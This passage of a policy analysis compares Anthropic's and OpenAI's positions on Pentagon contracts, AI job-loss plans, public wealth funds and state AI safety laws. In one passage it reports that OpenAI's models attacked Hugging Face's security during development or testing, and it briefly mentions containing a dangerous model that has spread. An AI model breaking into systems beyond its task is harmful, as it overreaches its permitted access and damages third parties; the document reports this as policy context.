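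The label therefore still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

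### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of the ban. It published the main clauses, including stronger wording on surveillance added on 2 March, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
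| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not direct weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | The model may not make decisions that the same rules reserve for a person |
| Enforcement | By contract only; Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude | OpenAI hosts the model in the cloud, runs and updates its safety filters, and has cleared staff involved |

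The surveillance clause is in some ways stronger than Anthropic's. It covers the deliberate tracking of individuals as well as mass monitoring, and it closes the data-broker loophole for this one contract. The department said its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could exempt data on Americans that an agency collects while watching foreigners.

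The weapons clause is weaker, because the department writes much of the policy that the clause refers to. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's laws and policies even if they later change. In the published wording, however, only the directive on testing is dated, and the clause on human control doesn't specify a version of the rules. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, but a model in the cloud could choose targets for a drone with a data link, at least until someone jammed the link.

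In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei, who was angry and runs a competitor, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI can change the layer's filters while the military is using the model, which gives it more technical control over live operations than Anthropic had. By the appeals court's reasoning, that control should make OpenAI a larger supply-chain risk than Anthropic. The main difference is that the department agreed to OpenAI's control. OpenAI told the government that it should not have labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

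OpenAI has since loosened its position on weapons. In February, one of its red lines was that its technology must not be used to direct autonomous weapons. In July, OpenAI announced new principles in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). They do not require a human decision on every action if people have made informed choices about the type of target, the area and the duration. A drone that picks its own targets within those bounds is an autonomous weapon by most definitions. OpenAI says its approach evolved with changes in capabilities, safeguards and threats.

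In January, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He told the company that the department's many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of two of those vendors, OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity.

### OpenAI's help for oversight bodies

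In August OpenAI offered to strengthen the public institutions that oversee national security agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that small teams using "paper-era methods" can't review systems that work at machine speed. The company will provide $5 million over a year in training, technical support and credits for its products. It will also test tools that let authorised reviewers examine a model's inputs, its outputs and the other software it used. The reviewers keep control of the evidence, and OpenAI says it does not oversee the government and should not.

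These tools would help an inspector find out whether an agency broke a rule, but they don't create any rules. Suppose an agency buys the location records of a million people and has a model list everyone who visited a certain clinic. With good logs, an inspector could reconstruct the whole search and still conclude that buying the data was legal. Amodei's proposal would make the purchase illegal, but inspectors would still need tools like OpenAI's to catch an agency that bought the data in secret.

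The initiative is also small, at one fortieth of the maximum value of Anthropic's 2025 defence agreement, and some of the money returns to OpenAI through use of its own products. This is a problem when an inspector relies on OpenAI's software to examine an agency's use of OpenAI's models, although the company promises tools that work with other models where feasible. Software also cannot protect inspectors from dismissal, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

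### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Amodei is unelected, and the appeals court held that the President and the Secretary are responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. But Anthropic's refusal to sell was not much of a veto, because the department could go to another supplier and did so within hours.

The accusation would carry more weight if only one developer had a model good enough for a task, or if all developers adopted the same red lines, because their refusal would then work like a law that nobody had voted for. OpenAI says several other laboratories generally share its limits. The administration was interested in Mythos even while it was calling Anthropic a security risk, which suggests that it did not see all models as interchangeable.

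The executive branch writes many of the rules that define what is lawful, so accepting "all lawful uses" is less democratic than it appears. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, and a president issued Executive Order 12333, which governs much foreign intelligence work. Congress did not vote on either. A company that accepts all lawful uses is often letting officials set the limits on their own conduct.

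A statute would solve most of this, and Amodei's June proposals would write parts of Anthropic's two red lines into law. A statute would bind the department whichever developer it chose, whereas Anthropic's refusal mainly moved the work to a competitor. The proposal on weapons is less strict than the contract, since it allows fully autonomous weapons abroad. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic's objection was that Claude wasn't reliable enough yet. If Congress considered the limits and rejected them, Anthropic could still decline to sell, but it could no longer claim to be filling a gap that lawmakers had overlooked.

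### Checks on the companies

Amodei is equally suspicious of his own industry. He cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured governments or began to act like them, and he doubts that it is safe to leave AI entirely to either companies or the state. Besides regulation, he wants AI companies to have more separation of powers than ordinary businesses. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and he says the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

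The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board, which is more power than most companies give outsiders. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent, so the Trust is weakest as a check when shareholders are united against the trustees.

OpenAI plans to build up a kind of "case law" as it decides which government uses to support. It promises to share its precedents within the company and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles, but it does not promise to publish the precedents themselves. Courts publish their decisions so that others can criticise them and hold judges to them.

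Neither arrangement deals directly with a company that uses its own models to gain political power. The mandatory risk reports that Anthropic proposes wouldn't cover this, since it isn't among the framework's four risks. Embedded evaluators might notice it, but only if the law required them to look for it and allowed them to report their findings outside the company.

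## Plans for job losses and for sharing AI's gains

Employers and governments depend on people's work, and most adults live on their wages. If AI could do most jobs, people would lose bargaining power along with their pay. Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for that possibility in 2026. Neither plan is a bill, and neither includes a cost estimate.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI hasn't caused mass unemployment in the United States. The best evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations, even after controlling for events that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady.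 The paper's August 2026 revision put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026).

The 19% decline is relative to other occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared. The figure would be the same if young people's employment grew by 10% in other occupations and fell by 11% in the exposed ones.

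Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the harm in the government's household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either. The two studies are compatible, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a teacher widens the gap in the payroll data without adding to unemployment.

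An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen most in occupations exposed to AI. But fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people as other firms.

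AI may be affecting pay rather than employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In those with the most AI use, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The drop was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Part of this may reflect the end of the unusually large raises that low earners got just after the pandemic. If the finding holds up, plans that take effect only when unemployment rises may not help workers whose wage growth has slowed.

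### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic (2026) organises its Economic Policy Framework around three levels of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. At every level, it wants better statistics, a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble, and modern systems for paying unemployment insurance. Many states still use old systems that could not cope during the pandemic. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers.

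At 5%, the economy looks normal, but people have to change jobs and skills faster than usual. Anthropic's main proposal for this tier is a capital account for every American. A 2025 law already puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic would make the accounts permanent and extend them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, then to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies as well as index funds.

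These accounts grow too slowly to help with a sudden shock. At 7% a year, $1,000 seeded at birth becomes about $3,380 by age 18. A worker who gets $1,000 today and loses her job in two years will have about $1,145. For her to have $20,000 by then, the government would need to give her about $17,500 now. Giving that much to everyone in the American labour force, about 172 million people, would cost around $3 trillion. Anthropic concedes that the accounts won't cushion near-term job losses and wants to start them early because they need time to compound.

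AI shares make some sense as insurance, since they would probably rise in value if AI replaced workers. They would also give AI companies millions of new shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both moving towards stock market listings when the framework came out. Once listed, they could enter the indexes, and the existing accounts would then hold their shares without any rule change.

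The first tier also includes wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, and tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them. The credits are hard to target. Suppose a company has 100 eligible workers and would have kept 80 of them anyway. A credit of $5,000 per worker costs $500,000 and saves at most 20 jobs, or at least $25,000 per job saved. Anthropic acknowledges that such schemes can also prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

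At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work. Anthropic's priority for this tier is to extend unemployment insurance. Most states pay it for up to 26 weeks, and a federal programme from 1970 adds weeks when a state's unemployment is high. Its usual triggers also require the rate to be well above its level in the previous two years, so a state where unemployment stays at 10% can lose the extra weeks. Anthropic would make the extension automatic and uniform across states.

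The proposal would add monthly payments for basic needs to people whose unemployment insurance has run out. New entrants to the job market who can't find work would also qualify. Ordinary unemployment insurance excludes them because it requires a work history, and young people are the group AI seems to have hurt most. Anyone who took a job in a field with worker shortages, such as healthcare or teaching, would get more.

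If disruption at this level happened faster than the economy could adapt, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement". These would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors. The framework doesn't describe a specific rule. A cap on layoffs would be the obvious one, but it would bind only firms that have staff to lay off, so a new company that used AI from the start could undercut them.

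In the highest tier, the economy booms while a large share of people can't find work, so governments would have to replace their income for years. Anthropic would gradually move everyone towards the same basic payment, since it gets harder to justify paying people according to a salary they earned long ago. It also wants more public spending on work such as teaching and care. It lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on AI use as ways to raise money, and basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shares for workers as ways to distribute it. It says it is not ready to advocate any of these mechanisms.

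Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed taxes on computing power and on the tokens that models generate among its ideas for moderate disruption, and admitted that they would reduce the company's own revenue. The 2026 framework mentions levies on AI use, the tax that would cost Anthropic the most, only in its highest tier, which is for unemployment worse than any on record. This isn't quite a retreat, because the 2025 paper warned that its ideas weren't necessarily Anthropic's positions.

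### Why unemployment is a weak trigger

The unemployment rate counts only people who are out of work and looking for it. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, though the economy lost 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Under a rule tied to unemployment, the month would have counted as good news, even though the average worker was slightly worse off, with hourly pay up 3% over the year and prices up 3.7%. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes an economist who attributes the small labour force to ageing and lower immigration, so AI may have had little to do with it.

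If AI eliminated two million jobs and everyone who lost one kept looking for work, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 5.2%. If half of them stopped looking, it would rise only to 4.6%, and if they all stopped, it would hardly change. Pay cuts don't affect the unemployment rate.

Anthropic knows this and tells governments to also watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income. But it sets no thresholds for these and doesn't say what should happen if they worsen while unemployment stays low. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better main trigger, because people who stop looking for work still count as not having one. A second trigger for younger workers would cover the group with the clearest losses so far.

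Anthropic's tiers also leave a wide gap between the second and the third. Gizmodo gives the historical peak of American unemployment as 25%, in 1933. Unemployment of 15% or 20% that lasted for years would be a disaster, but it would fall in this gap because it would not exceed that peak.

### How well the tools have worked

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. Hyman and colleagues (2024), whom Anthropic cites, studied an American programme for people who had lost jobs to foreign competition. It paid half the difference to workers aged 50 and over for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second. Using records from Virginia, the researchers compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified went back to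 work sooner and earned more in total, and the programme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts.

Canada and Germany got weaker results. The Canadian scheme was a randomised experiment, which is the stronger design. It offered displaced workers three quarters of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer slightly increased the share who did so, but saved the government little or nothing on unemployment benefits. Germany offered older workers half the difference between their old and new pay, but few people used the scheme, and evaluators found no clear effect on employment. With one success and two disappointing results, wage insurance is worth testing again but is not proven enough to rely on. It also works by getting people to accept worse jobs quickly, so it depends on such jobs being available.

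Some types of training have worked better than others. American trials of general government retraining have found modest gains for adults and little for young people. Sectoral programmes, which train people for jobs that local employers need to fill, do much better. Katz and colleagues (2020) reviewed several randomised trials of these programmes and found earnings gains from just over a tenth to more than a third, mostly because people moved into better-paid industries.

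Those programmes screened their applicants and served mainly low-wage workers, so they may be less help to a 50-year-old accountant. Choosing which sector to train people for is also risky now. Per Scholas in New York, one of the most successful providers, trained people for entry-level computer support jobs, which AI may automate next. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says that the evidence on retraining is mixed and may not carry over to AI.

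Extended unemployment benefits have the strongest evidence. It is normally hard to tell whether longer benefits cause unemployment, because governments extend them when unemployment is already high. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using errors in the official statistics. Some states extended benefits only because early figures overstated their unemployment, so the researchers could compare them with states in similar economic conditions that had not extended benefits. They concluded that the extensions in the Great Recession, to as long as 99 weeks, raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Ganong and colleagues (2021) found that the extra weekly payments during the pandemic also did little to keep people from taking jobs, and that they helped families keep spending.

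Both studies are about slumps that ended. Paying people to wait makes sense when their old jobs, or similar ones, will come back. If AI has permanently replaced those jobs, longer benefits still keep families fed, but they become in effect a pension that needs permanent funding.

### OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age"

OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026, two months before Anthropic's framework, and called the ideas in it "intentionally early and exploratory". Altman said of them, "Some will be good. Some will be bad", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

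The boldest idea is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, and pay the returns to every citizen. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes that the paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports the fund, arguing that if machines create most of the wealth, the money goes to whoever owns them, so more people should own them.

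OpenAI wants the tax system to rely less on wages and more on capital, with higher capital gains taxes at the top, taxes on sustained profits from AI, and perhaps taxes on automated labour. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) points out that the United States now taxes wages more heavily than capital. The top federal rate is 37% on wages but 20% on capital gains, and companies pay 21% on profits.

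An example illustrates the paper's point about Social Security. A worker on $60,000 and her employer together pay about $9,200 a year in payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare. If AI replaces her and her whole salary becomes profit, the company owes $12,600 in corporate tax, but that money goes into the general budget, and the government also loses her income tax. Raising the corporate rate wouldn't replace Social Security's lost revenue unless Congress also transferred money to the program.

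OpenAI proposes a safety net that expands automatically. Unemployment benefits, wage insurance, cash assistance and training vouchers would increase when measures of job displacement crossed preset thresholds, and shrink again as conditions improved. This is better than waiting for Congress to act in the middle of a crisis. But setting the thresholds is the hard part, and the accounts of the paper don't include any.

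The proposal on working hours calls for employers and unions to run 32-hour-week pilots "with no loss in pay that hold output and service levels constant", as quoted by CFO Dive. To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40, workers would have to get 25% more done per hour. An accounting firm with good AI tools might manage that, but a nursing home that needs someone at each bedside probably couldn't, and it would have to hire more staff.

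| Subject | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's paper |
|---|---|---|
| When help expands | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, or a record high | Automatic thresholds, without figures |
| Public ownership | Capital accounts now; a sovereign wealth fund as an option for the highest tier | A public wealth fund that pays every citizen, with no size or source of money |
| Taxes | Options for the highest tier, without rates | Higher taxes on capital and AI profits, without rates |
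| Working hours | No specific proposal | Trials of a 32-hour week at full pay |
| Use of AI at work | Retention credits; possible limits on the pace of displacement | A formal say for employees; incentives to keep and train them |

### What a public stake would pay

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI later offered to donate between 1% and 5% of its shares to the fund, and had discussed the idea with White House officials for over a year. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026), a wire story from July, credits the news to the Financial Times.

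A 5% stake in OpenAI would be a lot for the company to give away, but it would provide each American with very little income. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, values the company at $850 billion, so the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund holding it paid out 4% a year, each person would get $5 a year.

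The Next Web compares OpenAI's idea to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. That fund holds roughly $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or more than $100,000 each, and in 2025 it paid each of them $1,000. A national fund would need $8.5 trillion, ten times OpenAI's value, to pay $1,000 a person at 4% a year. That gap could shrink if AI companies grow as much as they expect. For now, a donated stake is symbolic, and a substantial dividend would require taxes or much larger holdings.

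Politicians have gone further than the companies. Stan reports that President Trump, whose administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, was interested in the public owning shares of AI companies, though no legal mechanism existed. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. His bill would tax AI companies to fill a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends and supports housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Congress would set the size of this tax, whereas OpenAI can choose how much it donates.

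### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's and Microsoft's largest public pledges in this area are for training. In July 2025 Microsoft promised $4 billion over five years, in cash and its own AI and cloud services, to schools, colleges and nonprofits. A month later Google promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and tools at American universities. Both programmes teach people to use AI, which helps workers whose jobs change and creates customers for the companies, but would do little for people whose occupations disappear.

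Zuckerberg disputed the premise in an essay that July. He rejected a future in which AI does all the valuable work and humanity lives on a dole, and said Meta would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals. That is an attractive aim, but it is not an employment policy. If one lawyer with such an assistant can do the work of five, the other four will still need clients, even though they have assistants too.

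### What the companies have funded

Anthropic began its Economic Futures Program in June 2025 (Semafor, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*) and committed $10 million to it that autumn. Alongside Amodei's June 2026 essay, it pledged $350 million more, with $200 million for research and $150 million for a national fellowship. The fellowship is meant to help people early in their careers spread the benefits of AI to communities across the country, so it is both a jobs programme and a way to promote Anthropic's product.

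The research fund expects most of its grants to be between $5 million and $30 million, so it would fund between 7 and 40 projects. It will consider trials of capital accounts, retention credits, guaranteed jobs, and basic incomes large enough to live on. Its best idea is a "fire drill", in which a state would rapidly expand promising programmes for its job seekers to see whether they still work at scale. Most training programmes with good results were small, and nobody knows whether they can grow tenfold in a year.

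OpenAI has spent much less. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 grants totalling $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for the company's models. The grants average about $71,000 each. Some of the projects would address gaps in the April paper. A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will match signs of disruption to policy responses, and the Tax Foundation will analyse options for taxing AI. Other projects are unrelated to jobs, such as a study of hospital records in Brazil. The results are due in 2027.

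Even the larger pledge is small next to the problem. One proposal in Anthropic's 2025 collection, for helping workers displaced by automation, would start at about $700 million a year, so $350 million would pay for about six months of it. But $200 million is a substantial amount for research, and good trials could save governments from wasting far more. The drawback is that the company choosing what to study has a stake in the results. Anthropic wants grantees to publish their findings as they go, including before a trial ends, which helps.

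### What this has to do with safety

Amodei writes that policy can help most by "buying us time". He means time for people and institutions to adjust to AI, which is different from time to make it safe, because a policy like wage insurance doesn't delay training runs.

These plans affect safety mostly through politics. People who expect to share in AI's gains have less reason to oppose data centres or the companies that build them, which could make AI safer or more dangerous. A frightened public might push politicians into crude bans, and a good safety net could leave room for better rules. But public opposition may also be one of the few things that can slow the companies down, and a dividend would weaken it.

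Critics of OpenAI's paper think it distracts from regulation. Fortune (2026) reports the charge that the paper is cover for "regulatory nihilism", and OpenAI did oppose a strict Californian safety bill in 2024. Tech Policy Press calls the paper a "policymercial", pointing to a section on AI-assisted entrepreneurs that gives state and federal government no role. Futurism objects that a wealth fund would tie the public's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, and that unemployment insurance and basic income are better tested.

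The second half of the paper is about safety, which counts against the charge that the paper is a distraction. It calls for audits of the most powerful models, plans for containing a dangerous model that has already spread, and reports of near misses. These reports would cover more than Anthropic's June definition of a reportable incident, since they would include worrying reasoning by a model that had harmed no one. OpenAI also asked for mandatory federal testing in June, so the paper didn't replace a safety agenda. Critics also said the paper let OpenAI look generous without committing to much. That was fair in April, and the later offer of shares only partly answers it.

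Job policy and safety policy compete for the public's attention, and unemployment is much easier to picture than loss of control over AI. They needn't compete for votes in Congress, because different committees write tax law and technology law.

Anthropic's possible limits on job displacement would slow the use of AI in workplaces but not directly slow the development of new models, even though they seem the most closely linked to safety of these plans. A developer could obey them and still use its best model to build the next one. Lost sales might slow development somewhat by leaving less money for training. Slowing the growth of capabilities would do more, since it would delay both dangerous models and job losses.

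Public ownership could make safety rules harder to enforce. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and blocking a release cut the company's value by 10%, the public fund would lose over $4 billion. Officials might still block the release, but they and voters with AI shares in their capital accounts would have a new reason to hesitate. A fund that held the whole market would reduce the problem, because a fall in one company's value would barely affect the fund. Congress could also separate the fund's managers from the officials who decide on releases.

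## State laws and federal preemption

Most of the developers' requests need an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. Laws in California, New York and Illinois are the main American rules that require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. If Congress preempted these laws without replacing them, developers would go back to voluntary commitments.

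### How preemption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal law displaces, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can say in a statute which state laws it is preempting. Courts can also find preemption when the statute doesn't mention it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), this happens when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for the states, when nobody could obey both the federal and state laws, or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals.

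Suppose federal law required a risk report once a year and California required one every six months. A developer could obey both. California's rule would survive if Congress meant the federal rule as a minimum, but not if Congress meant it as a maximum.

A clause that protects state law does not always work. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued under local law because her car had no airbag. The federal statute said that complying with it did not exempt carmakers from such lawsuits, but the Supreme Court still threw out the case because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. Courts could also block state lawsuits under a federal AI law, even if it had a clause preserving them.

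The bluntest proposal so far was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Financial Times had reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it. Anthropic opposed it. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei objected that it would have blocked state action without offering a federal alternative, though he would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

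### The developers' record on state bills

California's SB 1047, from 2024, was the strictest of the main state bills. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments. One of its main requests was that the state not be able to sue over poor safety practices before they caused harm. Legislators made that change and several others, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September.

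Anthropic's own position has shifted a good deal. In 2024 it asked California to give up most enforcement that would take place before a disaster, and in 2026 it wants the federal government to be able to block a model before one happens. Amodei explains the change by saying the evidence of danger is now much stronger. That is reasonable, but OpenAI can give the same reason for its own changes.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly requires disclosure. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. According to KQED, Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill, three weeks before it became law. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption.

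OpenAI's position on SB 53 has changed. In August 2025 the company asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a similar agreement, as PYMNTS reported. A year later it asked the state to make the law stricter. It wanted developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had broken during development or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law OpenAI had opposed, and connects the change to the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. But in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs says simply that the company "has supported" SB 53. This is accurate for the period since the law passed but misleading about OpenAI's earlier position on the bill.

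New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI subpoenaed over his work on SB 53, says OpenAI weakened the act by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's law. The final version cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic also came to support the act, though its co-founder Jack Clark had complained in June 2025 that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies.

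OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in May 2026, while the legislature was still considering it. This looks like a real change for the company, because the bill adds mandatory outside audits. Calvin told Politico, in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, that he would have expected OpenAI to lobby for a version without them.

OpenAI's endorsements came much later in the process. On 9 September it backed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. Stanciuc reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before, so the endorsement could not have affected those two. The bills covered a system for approving independent safety assessors (SB 813), standards for AI auditors (AB 1405), protections for children who use companion chatbots (SB 1119), and screening of orders for synthetic DNA (AB 1864).

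| Bill | Developer | First position | Later position | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Support only if amended | Benefits probably outweigh costs | Legislators amended the bill |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed | The bill died | None |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Endorsed before passage | Unchanged | None |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | Opposed; sought another way to comply | Reversal: asked for a stricter law | The attack on Hugging Face |
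| RAISE Act | Anthropic | Too broad, according to Clark | Reversal: supported | The final act was narrower |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI | Pressed for a version closer to SB 53 | Supported | The act now matched California's law |
| SB 315 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Endorsed | Unchanged | None |
| SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119, AB 1864 | OpenAI | Had not endorsed some of them | Reversal: endorsed all four | A recent jump in AI capabilities |

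Anthropic and OpenAI still disagree about the safety bill that the Massachusetts senate passed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports the bill, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested something closer to the Illinois law. By September OpenAI was saying that it supported the audits in the Massachusetts legislation, though it may still object to other parts.

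### OpenAI's 2026 proposals and SB 1047

Salvaggio found many of the same ideas in OpenAI's April 2026 paper and in the bill OpenAI had lobbied Newsom to veto (*OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, 2026).

| SB 1047 | OpenAI's April 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| Third-party audits of frontier models | "Auditing regimes" |
| Reports of safety incidents | "Incident reporting" |
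| Safety protocols before deployment | Testing and evaluation by companies before deployment |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups | A "right to AI", with wider access for schools, libraries and poorer communities |

OpenAI's federal blueprint in June added whistleblower protection, which was also in SB 1047. But the resemblance is closer in the topics covered than in the details. SB 1047 would have created legal duties that California's attorney general could enforce in court, and it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither the April paper nor the June blueprint contains an equivalent ban.

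Salvaggio's sympathetic reading is that OpenAI objected to a state making these rules, or to the details, more than to the bill's aims. OpenAI's 2024 letter against the bill supports this reading. The company argued there that Congress should regulate frontier AI, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, remarked that the letter did not criticise a single provision.

OpenAI's later behaviour fits this reading less well. If it objected only to state regulation, one would expect it to have asked Congress for similar duties. Instead, in March 2025 it asked for relief from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government (Fortune, 2025). The following year it began endorsing state laws. Politico notes that those laws create little new liability and no massive penalties, so OpenAI probably objected to SB 1047's enforcement at least as much as to its being a state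 bill. OpenAI may also have changed its mind about the danger since then, which is the reason Lehane gives.

### What each developer would leave to the states

Anthropic's June framework sets the most demanding condition for preemption. It opposes preempting state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework. Even then, federal law would displace only state rules on functions Congress has expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. It would not displace state law by implication, and complying with it would not make a company immune from state lawsuits. The wording seems designed to prevent a repeat of the airbag case.

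OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". States would pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard, and Congress would then adopt that standard and preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep control of subjects such as child safety, electricity and AI education. Lehane told Politico that he modelled the plan on data privacy, where the technology industry got nearly identical laws through many state legislatures while Congress did nothing. Privacy advocates generally regarded those laws as giveaways to the industry.

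The plan makes it cheaper to comply, since one safety framework can satisfy several states. It also makes it hard for any state to go further, because a stricter rule in one state makes the laws differ until the others copy it. In July Lehane warned legislators against "policy creep" beyond the shared elements, but in September he wrote that harmonising the laws did not mean freezing them. Illinois added a stricter rule on audits and OpenAI approved, so the company evidently accepts some additions, but its objections in Massachusetts suggest that it wants to influence which ones states adopt.

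Preemption could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress can preempt state laws immediately, but the tests and certified assessors in OpenAI's blueprint don't exist yet. If they took 18 months to build, a developer with a major release every six months could release about three models subject to neither state nor federal rules. OpenAI says preemption should come once the federal framework is "in place", which could mean when the President signs the law or when the tests begin. Congress could remove the ambiguity by keeping state laws in force until CAISI is evaluating models.

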